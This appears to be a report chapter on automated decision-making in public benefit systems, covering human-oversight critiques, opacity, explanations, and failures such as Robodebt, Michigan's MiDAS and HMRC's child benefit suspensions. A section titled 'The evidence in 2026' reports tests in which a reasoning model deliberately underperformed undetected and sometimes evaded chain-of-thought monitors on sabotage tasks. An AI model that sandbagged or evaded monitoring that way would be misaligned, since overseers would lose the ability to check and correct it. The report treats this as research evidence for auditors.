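Green concludes more broadly from the older evidence that requiring human oversight creates a false sense that flawed systems are safe. Policymakers allow agencies to use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it, because they assume that people can catch its errors, but the evidence shows that people mostly cannot. When a system causes harm, the frontline official who was supposed to catch the error gets the blame, rather than the people who chose the system.

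Green's survey supports the claim about policymakers' assumption. He found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and those who discussed evidence usually expressed doubts. Twenty of the 41 documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, so an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a nominal human approval. Another 14 stress the official's discretion. The survey is less useful as a guide to how common each approach is, because ten of those 14 documents concern controversial American risk assessments that Green sought out.

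Most of the argument depends on the claim that people can't catch errors. Green cites evidence that people defer to algorithms too much in some cases and too little in others. American judges, for example, often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial. He counts this as harmful because it increases detention, although a judge might reply that the algorithm leaves out things the law requires her to consider. He also cites evidence that judges treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, which is harder to defend.

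The newer experiments support a slightly different version of this premise. People do reject some of the machine's outputs, but often for reasons that have little to do with whether those outputs are wrong. A claimant who is wrongly denied may be no better off than if people accepted every output.

#### Rare and gross errors

One argument for human review is that reviewers don't need to catch every error. They may miss small miscalculations but still stop absurd ones, such as a benefit payment of $1 million or a fraud flag on a claimant who has died. On this view, review is worthwhile if it prevents a few disasters, even if it doesn't lower the overall error rate.

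Green himself cites an evaluation that gives the reply some support. Staff in Allegheny County, who consult child-welfare risk scores when deciding which families to investigate, overrode many of the algorithm's errors. But he also describes a case in which Detroit police missed an obvious error and arrested a man solely because of an incorrect facial recognition match.

People catch some gross errors and miss others, possibly because Allegheny's staff had other information about the family to compare with the score, while the Detroit police seem to have treated the match itself as the evidence. If that's right, an agency that wants a person to stop gross errors should give that person information besides the software's output.

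#### False security and blame

Green uses the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis* to show how oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. The case concerned COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence, because it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

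This is a convincing criticism of the court's reasoning, but weaker evidence that oversight requirements cause governments to adopt bad systems. Proving this causal claim would require showing that courts and agencies would have rejected those systems if they couldn't point to a human reviewer. Some might have adopted them anyway, without a reviewer.

The Detroit case is better evidence about blame. All three companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the arrest on the people who used it. The police chief called it "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but thinks the chief and the vendors are more responsible because they chose to use such a system.

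Even a good reviewer will miss something eventually, and whoever bought the system can then blame the person who signed the approval.

### Humanwashing

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent critique of the language that agencies and suppliers use. The term, modelled on "greenwashing", means describing a system as having a "human in the loop" mainly to make it look good, without disclosing its possible drawbacks.

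They trace the problem partly to the word "loop". Someone who controls a robot remotely is part of a loop, because information flows from the robot's sensors to the operator and instructions flow back to its motors. With an unemployment claim, however, evidence arrives from several places and a decision goes out to the claimant, with no routine path back. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" just means keeping them informed, so the phrase can suggest that a person controls a system when that person only receives information about it.

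They advise asking whether the person helps to train the model or takes part in real decisions, how that person affects those decisions, and what evidence supports this. A fuller check would also cover what the person can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening changes anything. Adding a person does not guarantee an improvement. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of over a hundred studies in which people combined with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone.

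Wilson and colleagues say that a claim of human oversight is probably humanwashing if the person has no evident effect on decisions. This test is too strict for a reviewer whose job is to stop rare disasters, who might do nothing visible for a year and then prevent one. The paper also doesn't document a particular agency humanwashing, and it calls for field research on what these reviewers do. But the questions are easy to ask, and an agency that can't answer them has no good basis for calling its approval step a safeguard.

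An agency could also send the results of appeals back to the officials who approved the original decisions. This would give them the feedback that the professionals in the Commission's study said they lacked.

### Testing oversight before adoption

Green proposes that before using any high-stakes algorithm, an agency should have to justify it and then get public approval. He doesn't want governments to ban algorithms in general, or to remove the human reviewers and let algorithms run by themselves.

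In its justification, the agency first considers whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban police facial recognition, for example, however accurate it became. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. Software can do most or all of the work if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, but officials should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, officials should decide by default and use the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

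A single unemployment claim can contain both kinds of decision. Reliable software could settle whether the worker earned enough, since that is mostly arithmetic. But an official should probably decide whether she had a good reason to resign, even if the software is good, because that depends on her circumstances.

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must first show by experiment that they can. Green suggests first testing members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who will use the system. These tests could compare different ways of organising the review. In one method, the reviewer makes a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion. This can improve the results, but it takes time, which is a problem for reviewers who have 3.6 minutes per case.

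The agency then publishes its report for approval. Green's model for local governments is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could follow the procedure for new US regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains how it has responded to them.

One weakness is that agencies would be testing systems they already want to use. Officials may also be more careful in an experiment than in routine work with a heavy caseload. An agency could reduce both problems by letting outside researchers run the test and giving reviewers the same caseload they will have in practice. Green also wants monitoring to continue after adoption, partly because judges' use of risk scores has changed over time.

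The test should also compare the results of officials working alone, officials working with the software, and the software by itself, using similar cases with known correct outcomes. An agency that measures only how often reviewers correct the software will miss the errors reviewers introduce, which nearly cancelled out the benefit in the worked example.

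## What makes a decision system a black box

People may be unable to follow how a system reaches an answer for several reasons, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, publishing a program's code ends the secrecy, but it doesn't help a claimant who can't read code, and it explains little about a neural network that its own designers don't fully understand.

### Four sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and complexity that even a system's builders cannot understand. Rystrøm and colleagues use Burrell's work to separate glass-box from black-box systems. AI agents and long supply chains add a fourth source, fragmentation, in which no single party sees every step behind a decision.

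A decision system can be a black box because someone chooses to keep it secret. A supplier may hide a formula from competitors, and an agency may hide its fraud rules from people who would use them to avoid detection. The remedy is disclosure, which need not be public. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) suggests that courts could order confidential disclosure of a supplier's model specifications and test results to the court and, where appropriate, to the challenger's experts.

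Even if an agency publishes its code, the claimant, her lawyer and the official who signed the decision may not understand it without an expert's help or a translation into ordinary language. When the program applies written rules, that translation can be complete. For example, a notice stating that the claimant needed $3,000 in wages and that her employer reported $2,740 fully describes how the program applied that test.

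A large neural network can't be translated into readable rules, because its output depends on a huge number of learned values, and no single one of them stands for a rule such as "resigned without good reason". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, titled one section of an essay on advanced AI "Intellect we don't fully understand" (Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*). If a simpler model works well enough, using it is the best remedy for complexity. Otherwise, auditors have to test how the complex model behaves.

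A simple, readable model can be less fair than an opaque one, however. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that the easiest way for a limited model to reach acceptable accuracy is often to fit the majority and neglect minority groups or unusual cases. An agency should therefore compare both kinds of model on its own cases before choosing. Even a regression may be unreadable in practice if it has thousands of variables.

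Suppose an AI agent closes an unemployment claim because an employer's record never arrived. The agency wrote the agent's instructions, a cloud company ran the agent, a developer had updated the underlying model the week before, and the employer's software rejected the agent's request for the record. Information about the decision is fragmented because each party documents its own part. If such a system turns out to discriminate, it may be hard to tell whether the cause is the training data, the model's design or the agency's instructions.

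The remedy is a shared log that records every step and the version of each component, along with contracts that require suppliers to contribute to the log. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording each system's purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. The dossier would identify the model that handled the claim, but the agency would still need the log to find out that the employer's software had rejected the request.

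### Secret scores in court

Houston's school district used a statistical score in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The software company SAS calculated the score by comparing the progress of each teacher's students with the progress a model predicted. SAS treated the equations and code as trade secrets. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' expert testified that without access to them the scores would remain a "black box". A data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and teachers had no way to discover either.

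The federal court allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial but did not require SAS to disclose its trade secrets. The court reasoned that if a secret algorithm prevented fair procedure, the proper remedy was for the district to stop basing decisions about teachers on it. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to use unverified scores to dismiss teachers.

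Eric Loomis had lost a similar argument a year earlier in *State v. Loomis*, a case about the COMPAS risk score. The developer refused to disclose how the score weighted its factors. Wisconsin's supreme court found no violation of his rights, partly because he could check the questionnaire answers and public records that went into the score, and because the score was not the only basis for his sentence. The court also required a written warning to judges that the method was secret.

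Checking the inputs would reveal a conviction that belonged to someone else, but not a weight that was ten times too high. The Houston court's reasoning is stronger here, because it recognised that people also need some way to check the calculation. The warning adds little, since a judge who learns that the method is secret still can't tell whether a particular score is wrong.

Even with disclosure, a teacher in Houston would still have needed data on many other students to reproduce a single score, and an expert to run the calculation.

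### The same claim in two systems

Suppose the worker who lost her job applies for a hardship grant from an agency that awards it to anyone who scores at least 10 points on a five-item table.

| Item | Points available | Her recorded details | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 4 if under $1,500; 2 if $1,500 to $2,000 | $1,620 | 2 |
| Savings | 3 if under $2,000 | $900 | 3 |
| Dependent children | 1 each, up to 2 | One | 1 |
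| Rent | 2 if over 40% of income | $700 (43%) | 2 |
| Time out of work | 1 if three months or more | One month | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | | **8** |

An official can recompute this on paper. He can also give her a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have altered the result, such as "You would have qualified with a monthly income under $1,500." The table is short enough for him to list every other way she could have qualified, and the only one is to have a second child and to have been out of work for three months.

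The explanation may also expose a mistake. If her income was really $1,260 and software swapped two digits, she will see that she was under the limit. The correct figure gives her 10 points and the grant.

Now suppose the agency instead uses a large model trained on past awards. It takes in 400 pieces of information about her and produces a score of 0.46, below the 0.50 she needs. An official can't recompute that score by hand but can run the same version of the model on the same data and get 0.46 again. This confirms only that the agency reported the output correctly.

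He can still produce a counterfactual without understanding the model. He lowers her income in the file, runs the model again, and repeats until the score reaches 0.50. If that happens just below $1,430, the agency can truthfully tell her that she would have qualified with a monthly income under $1,430. If the error was in her income, this helps her as much as the explanation from the points table did.

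If the error was somewhere else, the statement about income may not help her at all. For example, if the file wrongly shows that she is still employed, the statement remains true but gives her no reason to check her employment record. With 400 inputs, thousands of different changes may have been enough to reach 0.50, and the agency chose one of them for the letter.

That choice can hide unlawful treatment. A different postcode or country of birth might also have won her the grant, but an agency is unlikely to volunteer this. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) observes that opacity makes it hard for people to tell whether a system discriminated against them. A truthful counterfactual about income could make this even harder by giving the claimant an innocent reason for the refusal.

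The counterfactual also doesn't explain why the limit is $1,430 rather than $1,500. Someone chose the $1,500 limit in the points table, and an official can ask that person to defend it. The $1,430 limit emerged from past awards without anyone choosing it, and it applies only to a claimant whose other 399 details match hers.

### Explanations made after the fact

Some methods try to show how much each input contributed to an output. One common approach makes many slightly altered copies of the claim, runs them all through the model and fits a simple formula to the results:

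*score ≈ 0.46 + a × (change in income) + b × (change in savings) + …*

If *a* is large, the agency reports that income was a major factor. But the formula only describes how the model behaves on claims similar to this one. The model itself used a different calculation, and another claimant's formula would have different values of *a* and *b*.

The explanation can depend on how far the method alters the figures. Suppose the model's score hardly changes for incomes between $1,430 and $1,700 but jumps below $1,430. If the method varies her income by up to $50 either way, the score barely moves and income seems irrelevant. If it varies her income by up to $300, some copies fall below $1,430 and income looks like the main reason for the refusal. Each explanation is accurate for the range of incomes tested.

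Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that explanations of black-box systems are limited to local approximations rather than exact causal pathways. An approximation can help an official decide what to check, but it is a poor basis for telling a claimant "this is why we refused you", which is roughly what many legal duties to give reasons require.

### What a language model writes about its reasoning

An LLM can explain its own decisions, but Caputo warns of hallucinated rationales, which cite factors that did not determine the outcome or evidence that is not in the file.

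He suggests practical remedies. An agency can require each explanation to cite specific evidence, check the citations against the file, and test the stated reason on similar cases. If the LLM attributes a refusal to income, an official can lower the income and run the claim again several times, since an LLM's answers can vary. If the LLM still recommends refusal, either the stated reason was false or the explanation left out another sufficient reason. If the recommendation changes, income mattered, but other facts may have mattered too.

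Newer models also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a justification written afterwards, because the model draws on it to produce the answer. It is still incomplete, since some of the computation never appears in words. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down also may not need the steps it writes.

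#### The evidence in 2026

Developers rely on these written steps to detect dangerous behaviour, and they call the ease of doing so "monitorability". In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which makes it harder for a model to deliberately leave something out.

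By September, OpenAI had reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. The system card, the technical document published with the model, described "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", as quoted by Gizmodo.

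These results came mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The company still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

The decline has continued with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which evades this monitoring better in some tests, according to system card passages that the commentator thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Monitors can still catch particular sabotage attempts when they have access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

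In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and his colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Better basic language prediction and some changes in model design improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could increase control over the text, as could training on material written by other models. The team calls both measures imperfect proxies but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

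Model design is partly a commercial choice. Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that their main worry was that other companies might follow this precedent and take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

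Very little of this research concerns benefit claims, and an agency's LLM would not normally have instructions to deceive its monitors, so the findings about evasion may matter little to a benefits office. The growth of unwritten reasoning matters more, because if a model can assess a simple claim without writing anything, the steps it does write may explain only part of its recommendation. An agency that files those steps as the reasons for its decision could mislead both the claimant and the court.

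#### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the model's internal activity instead of its text. They look for patterns of activation that correspond to particular concepts and trace how information moves through the network. Caputo suggests that this work might one day reveal whether a model considered an objection raised by a member of the public, or show activity associated with deception.

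Researchers might find a pattern associated with nationality inside a model as it processes a benefit claim. Because a model can represent a fact without using it, they would have to suppress the pattern and see whether the recommendation changed to learn whether nationality affected it. Even then, the model could have relied on other concepts that they had not looked for.

Caputo accepts that current interpretability techniques give limited insight into large models, and that experts disagree about when the results are meaningful. These techniques can support or undermine a specific suspicion, but they cannot yet fully explain to a claimant why a large model recommended refusing her claim.

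### Human officials are opaque too

Defenders of AI in government reply that nobody can look inside an official's head either. Caputo argues that when an examiner refuses a disability claim, we can't verify that her stated reasons were the real ones, and she may not know the real ones herself. He cites psychological research in which people could not accurately report what had influenced their judgements. Officials who give written reasons are held to account for what they say they did, and experienced officials learn to write reasons that survive review.

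Caputo goes further and claims that AI could make agencies easier to scrutinise. Since 1887, when Congress created a federal commission to regulate the railways, American agencies have become more expert and therefore harder for outsiders to follow. Courts could rarely judge the substance of expert decisions, so they checked procedure, which also became hard to follow. For example, a recent change to one number in an air-quality standard took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and had a 200-page introduction.

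An AI system could make such records easier to understand by summarising them and pointing out the assumptions behind a conclusion. When a benefit claim is refused, it could replace the standard letter with one that identifies the missing evidence. Caputo thinks AI can help most with large volumes of decisions made under fairly definite criteria. He is more worried about choices such as how to balance drug safety against patients' access to treatment, where an AI system could make a value judgement look like a neutral calculation.

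AI makes government easier to scrutinise only if the cost of checking government grows more slowly than the complexity of what it does. Caputo expects this because one audit can cover many decisions, but he concedes that his proposal fails if audit costs rise in step with complexity. The evidence from written reasoning counts against him so far, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the cheapest ways to check it and is becoming less reliable.

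Human reasoning is also opaque, but questioning an official can still reveal how she handled a case. A lawyer can ask which documents she opened, whether she knew the rule about reduced hours, and whether her manager had set a quota for refusals. She can answer without understanding her own mind. The lawyer can check her answers against records and other people's accounts, and she can lose her job for lying. An LLM's answers to the same questions are just more output to check, and it faces no similar penalty if they are false.

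Models have a different advantage in that an agency can rerun them, whereas an official who decided 1,000 claims twice would remember some or get tired. Suppose an agency reruns a model on 1,000 past claims, changing only the claimant's nationality, and 40 recommendations change. It then reruns the claims unaltered, and ten recommendations change by chance. The difference of 30 is good evidence that nationality affects the model's recommendations.

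The test can miss a model's response to a claimant's language or place of birth if the agency alters only the nationality field. When the agency corrects a fault in the model, the correction applies to every later claim, whereas correcting one examiner on appeal may not change how she decides the next one. But a fault in a shared system also affects every similar claim until someone notices it. This happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, although its averaging formula was simple enough for anyone to follow.

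An agency can check a model's decisions by making a named official responsible for them and giving her the means to rerun the model. To recheck a decision on a claim, she needs the exact version of the model that handled it, the data it received and the instructions it followed. If the supplier has replaced that version, she can test only the new one, which may treat the same claim differently.

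## How automated errors in government reach large numbers of people

A caseworker who misunderstands a rule makes mistakes in her own cases, but the same error in a program affects every case of that kind, in every office, until somebody fixes it. The program's mistakes are correlated, meaning that when one decision is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

An average error rate doesn't show how many people a single error can affect. Suppose 100 officials each decide 10,000 claims, and each official has a 5% chance of misreading a new rule. On average, five will misread it, affecting 50,000 claims. If they work independently, there is almost no chance that more than 20 will misread it. Suppose instead that one program decides all million claims, and there is a 5% chance that its programmer misread the rule. The expected number of affected claims is still 50,000, but the actual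 number will be either zero or a million.

When officials apply a rule themselves, those who read it correctly make others' mistakes easier to find. If one office refuses a claimant and another pays her neighbour in the same position, she can cite the neighbour's case as evidence of a mistake. A program that applies the rule wrongly refuses them both, so she has no such case to cite.

People can repeat the same error across many cases without any software. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions incorrectly recorded 26,000 carers as having been overpaid carer's allowance, and it pursued some of them for debts they did not owe because its own guidance was flawed. WiredGov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* reports that the department must review 200,000 cases, which will take about two years. Software can spread a mistake much faster than written guidance, and it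 may leave nobody in a position to object.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme that calculated and recovered supposed welfare overpayments. Its central calculation was a division, and it did not use machine learning, though it often appears in lists of AI failures.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office's records showed income for the year. Unless the person supplied better evidence, the software spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights. Take a woman who earns A$13,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing in them. Averaging gives:

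*A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight*

Under a simplified income test, she can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. The software therefore finds that the government overpaid her in each of the 13 fortnights:

*(500 − 150) × 0.50 = A$175 a fortnight*

*175 × 13 = A$2,275*

She owes nothing but receives a demand for A$2,275. Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned the same amount every fortnight. An expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme wrote in Austaxpolicy that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. They are especially unlikely for students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide. The method was least accurate for people who move in and out of work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

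Before Robodebt, software found about 300,000 discrepancies a year in the same records, and officials investigated the 20,000 or so that carried the highest risk. From 2016, a discrepancy became the basis for a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. The government expected to issue up to 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the cases officials had previously investigated in a year.

Recipients had trouble spotting the error because the notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt or when the overpayment had supposedly occurred. To disprove the debt, they often needed payslips from several years earlier. Some debts were older than the period for which the tax office asks people to keep records. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that some people could not respond because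 of disability or distress. In the department's figures, a false debt paid without dispute would have looked like a successful recovery.

The government received many warnings about Robodebt. Before the scheme began, lawyers advised that it did not comply with the law, but the department left the advice in draft. Colleen Taylor, a staff member, tried to raise concerns internally in 2017. Tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous individual appeals, but the department kept applying it to everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 and that the government persisted with it until November 2019.

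That month the government agreed to Federal Court orders in *Amato v Commonwealth* declaring that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It also announced that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone, and it scrapped the scheme the following May.

*Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee report, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The often-quoted figure of 470,000 is the number of debts, not people. The later Labor government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, though it had a political interest in emphasising its opponents' failure. Newspapers usually value the 2021 court settlement at A$1.8 billion, but most of that was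 refunds and cancelled debts rather than compensation for harm. Two mothers wrote to the Senate that their sons had died by suicide after receiving notices.

The scheme also lost money. By September 2019 the government had spent A$606 million on it and recovered A$785 million. The settlement included repayments of A$751 million, so on these figures the government lost about A$570 million before legal costs.

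### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to decide whether people had committed fraud, which staff had previously decided. MiDAS looked for discrepancies in claims and issued fraud findings by itself. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the agency also ran MiDAS on six years of earlier claims, so it accused some people over benefits they had received as far back as 2007.

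Fraud normally involves intent to deceive, which a mismatch between two records can't show. An employer may have entered the wrong date, or a claimant may have misunderstood a question, and an official could have asked them. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that automatically imposing large fines had made matters worse.

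As in Australia, the people accused learned too little to defend themselves. The state's auditor concluded in 2016 that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In autumn 2015, the agency had said that employees would start checking the findings. Local journalists reported on the false accusations in 2015 and 2016, and some of the accused filed a class action in 2015.

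Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that a state review of some of them found a 93% error rate, the best-known figure from the case. That rate applied to findings originally made without human review, so it shouldn't be extended to all 53,633. At the time of the settlement that InsuranceNewsNet reported, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings were false, or at least 40%, and it expected to find more as its review continued.

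Compensation took much longer than correction. The state argued that it did not owe the plaintiffs money, but the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against it in 2022 (Michigan Public, 2022). The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) announced an agreement that October, and a court approved the $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began.

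Relatively few people could share in the settlement. The AI Incident Database records that the system accused about 40,000 people, while the lawyers' list of eligible claimants had about 8,100 names. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) gives a lower figure of about 3,000 plaintiffs. The settlement covered only people whose money the state first seized on or after 9 March 2015. Those left out may still have received something, since a lawyer in the earlier settlement expected more than 35,000 people to have their fraud findings reversed, many with refunds.

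### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. The model scored each application partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The national data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

The authority's model used machine learning, unlike Robodebt, but officials made the decisions both before and after the authority adopted it, so it is misleading to describe the scandal as an algorithm accusing parents of fraud. When officials suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they could treat all the parents who used it as suspects. The authority also interpreted the law as all-or-nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not document €300 of her own contribution might have to repay the full €10,000.

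Parents struggled to find out what they had done wrong or which documents were missing. Even a parent who fully understood her case could lose it, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 2019. Pressure from parents' lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament led to a parliamentary inquiry, which published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The government resigned the next month. The scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents and pushed many of them deep into debt.

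The model probably influenced who came under suspicion, but the repayment rule determined how much they lost, so removing nationality from the model would have made the checks fairer without reducing the amount anyone had to repay.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. Nurses used to visit each person and set the weekly hours using their own judgement. In 2016 the state replaced that judgement with an algorithm. Nurses still interviewed each person, but the algorithm used the answers to assign the person to a category that determined the hours.

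The state reasonably defended the change on the grounds that different nurses gave different hours of care to people with similar needs. But some people with severe disabilities lost many hours of care even though their condition had not improved, and the nurses could not explain or change the new number of hours.

The algorithm used fixed rules that an expert with access to the program could follow, but the people affected had no such access. It took a lawsuit to reveal that the software had mishandled certain conditions, including cerebral palsy. In 2018 a state judge stopped the department from using the algorithm because it had not given proper public notice before adopting it. The harm in this case was lost care rather than false debts, and plaintiffs described going without meals.

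### Why most of the people a system flags can be innocent

A system can also accuse large numbers of honest people without containing any mistake. Suppose one million people claim a benefit and 1% of them are committing fraud. A test catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags only 5% of honest claimants:

*fraudulent claimants flagged = 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000*

*honest claimants flagged = 990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500*

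*share of flagged claimants who are fraudulent = 9,000 ÷ 58,500 ≈ 15%*

If 1% of a million claimants are committing fraud, a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants will flag 9,000 fraudulent claimants and 49,500 honest ones. About 85% of the people flagged are innocent, because there are 99 honest claimants for every fraudulent one. This base-rate problem is easy to miss when a supplier advertises that its test "catches 90% of fraud", which is true but leaves out how many honest people the test flags.

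| Share of claimants who are fraudulent | Fraud caught | Honest claimants flagged | Total flagged | Share of those flagged who are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 58,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 59,500 | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 18,900 | 48% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 92,500 | 49% |

Flagging fewer honest people improves the result much more than catching every fraudster, which barely improves it. Adding a second check that uses different information can reduce the number of honest people flagged. If the second check cleared 80% of the honest people in the first row and mistakenly cleared 10% of the fraudulent ones, 18,000 people would remain under suspicion, and 45% of them would be fraudulent. A second check based on the same records would achieve much less, because it would tend to repeat the same errors.

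Whether a 15% hit rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. A false alarm mainly takes up an official's time if she reads the file before contacting anyone, but if the agency stops payments before checking, 49,500 honest people lose income.

### The UK's child benefit suspensions

In 2025 the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit payments before checking with the families affected. HMRC pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, who usually lose their entitlement if they move abroad. It may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so it can go on paying for years after they leave. To find these cases, HMRC compared its claimant records with the Home Office's records of international flights.

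HMRC sensibly began with a pilot in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) shows that HMRC investigated 4,183 people whom travel records placed outside the UK for at least 12 weeks, and found 2,245 of them ineligible. The other 1,938 were cleared. They were only about 1% of the eligible claimants in the sample, but they were 46% of the people investigated, because confirmed ineligible claimants also made up only about 1% of the sample. This is roughly the result expected from the third row of the table.

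HMRC knew that the flight data were unreliable. The data included passengers who had booked and then cancelled, and a family that flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore first checked payroll tax records for evidence that each person was still working in the UK. This check ruled out 527 people before HMRC had contacted them or changed their payments.

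The expanded programme began in August 2025 without that check. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. At a working-level meeting, HMRC moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped, without formally assessing the risks. The search also grew from the previous 12 months of travel to five years, which nobody had planned. HMRC did not notice at first because the proportion of claimants who matched stayed about the same.

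By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 people. Travellers to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC's equality assessment had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families.

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment manually. But even if staff made each decision, they had a travel record suggesting the claimant was abroad and no longer had to check the tax record that might have shown otherwise. When HMRC later ran a simpler version of the tax check, using evidence it had held all along, it cleared 5,327 people, more than one in five of those whose payments had been suspended.

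Northern Ireland had the worst results. Residents can fly out of Belfast, fly back to Dublin and drive home across a border where nobody records the crossing. Of the 826 people in Northern Ireland who received enquiries, 744 (90%) turned out to be eligible, according to a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026).

The problem came to light through phone calls from claimants, which rose from 403 in the week of 22 September to 2,798 in the week of 20 October, while HMRC's general count of complaints did not increase. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. It let people confirm their eligibility by phone, restored payments and backdated them. The chair of the Treasury Committee called the dropped check a "costly error", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*.

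Early press figures on this case are out of date. HMRC had confirmed just over 3,600 people as eligible by the end of October, and Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* gave a much larger number the following January. The latest count, from July 2026, is about 14,400 eligible and 9,300 ineligible, with 100 still undecided. The share of closed cases found ineligible rose from 8% in December to 39% by July because people who were entitled to the money had answered quickly, while HMRC took longer to close the cases of those who had not replied. The 39% may be slightly too high, since HMRC ends payments to people who don't respond, and some of them may have been eligible.

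HMRC used the data to find thousands of incorrect claims. It estimates that the first expansion saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected for the year. By April, it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. The compensation is a poor measure of the harm because HMRC does not know how long families waited for their payments to resume.

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It now checks tax records first and gives people at least a month to reply before it suspends payments. Of about 650 cases closed by late July, almost half involved people who were ineligible, a higher share than before. The others were eligible but still had to prove that they lived in the UK.

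### Which of the failures opacity explains

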